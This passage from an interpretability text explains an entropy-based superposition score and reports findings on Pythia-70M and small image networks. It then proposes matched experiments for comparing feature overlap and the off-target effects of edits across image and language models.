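F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a superposition score. For example, if four entries are equally active in a layer with two neurons, F is 4 and the score is 2. A score above 1 means that the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons. In toy networks with known features, this score correlated at 0.94 with a measure based on the weights.

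Bereska and colleagues applied the measure to the language model Pythia-70M and to small image networks. In Pythia-70M, the score peaked in the early MLPs. In the image networks, they found that training against adversarial attacks could increase the number of features when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, and reduce it when the task was hard or the network was small. The two sets of experiments addressed different questions, so they can't be used to determine whether language models have more superposition than image models.

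The measure would also need care in such a comparison, because it depends on how common each feature is. If one of the four entries accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, the score falls from 2 to 1.28, even if the directions and their overlaps stay the same. Features for rare facts about people might therefore add little to a language model's score while still interfering with other features. A dictionary that splits one feature into several entries would raise the score.

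None of the studies described here measures overlap or off-target effects in image and language models under matched conditions. Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about research on superposition outside language, which uses different dictionaries, targets and sources of ground truth.

A fair test would compare models with the same width and similar training, at the same kind of location, because MLP neurons and residual stream coordinates behave differently. It would use the same type of autoencoder, with equal numbers of dictionary entries per dimension and active entries per token, and report how much variance each dictionary leaves unexplained. The training data would need similar variety, because a model trained on only a few kinds of image may have fewer features to store. The readouts must also match, including in whether they are linear.

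To compare interventions with the same care, researchers could adjust each edit until it changes the intended concept by the same amount, then measure its effect on an equally large and varied set of other concepts. Repeating the test with edits of the same size in random directions would show how much damage comes from the size of the edit alone.

An image-text model offers a partial shortcut because the same layers process both images and words. Researchers could change the model's representation of "red" to "blue" at the same layer for a photograph of a car and for a sentence about one, then compare the off-target effects. Width, weights and later readouts would be identical in both cases. However, this would test only the shared language model, which receives the image after an encoder has processed it. To compare image and language models, researchers would probably have to train two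 transformers of the same size, one on images and one on text. They would also need a way to match the variety of the two datasets.
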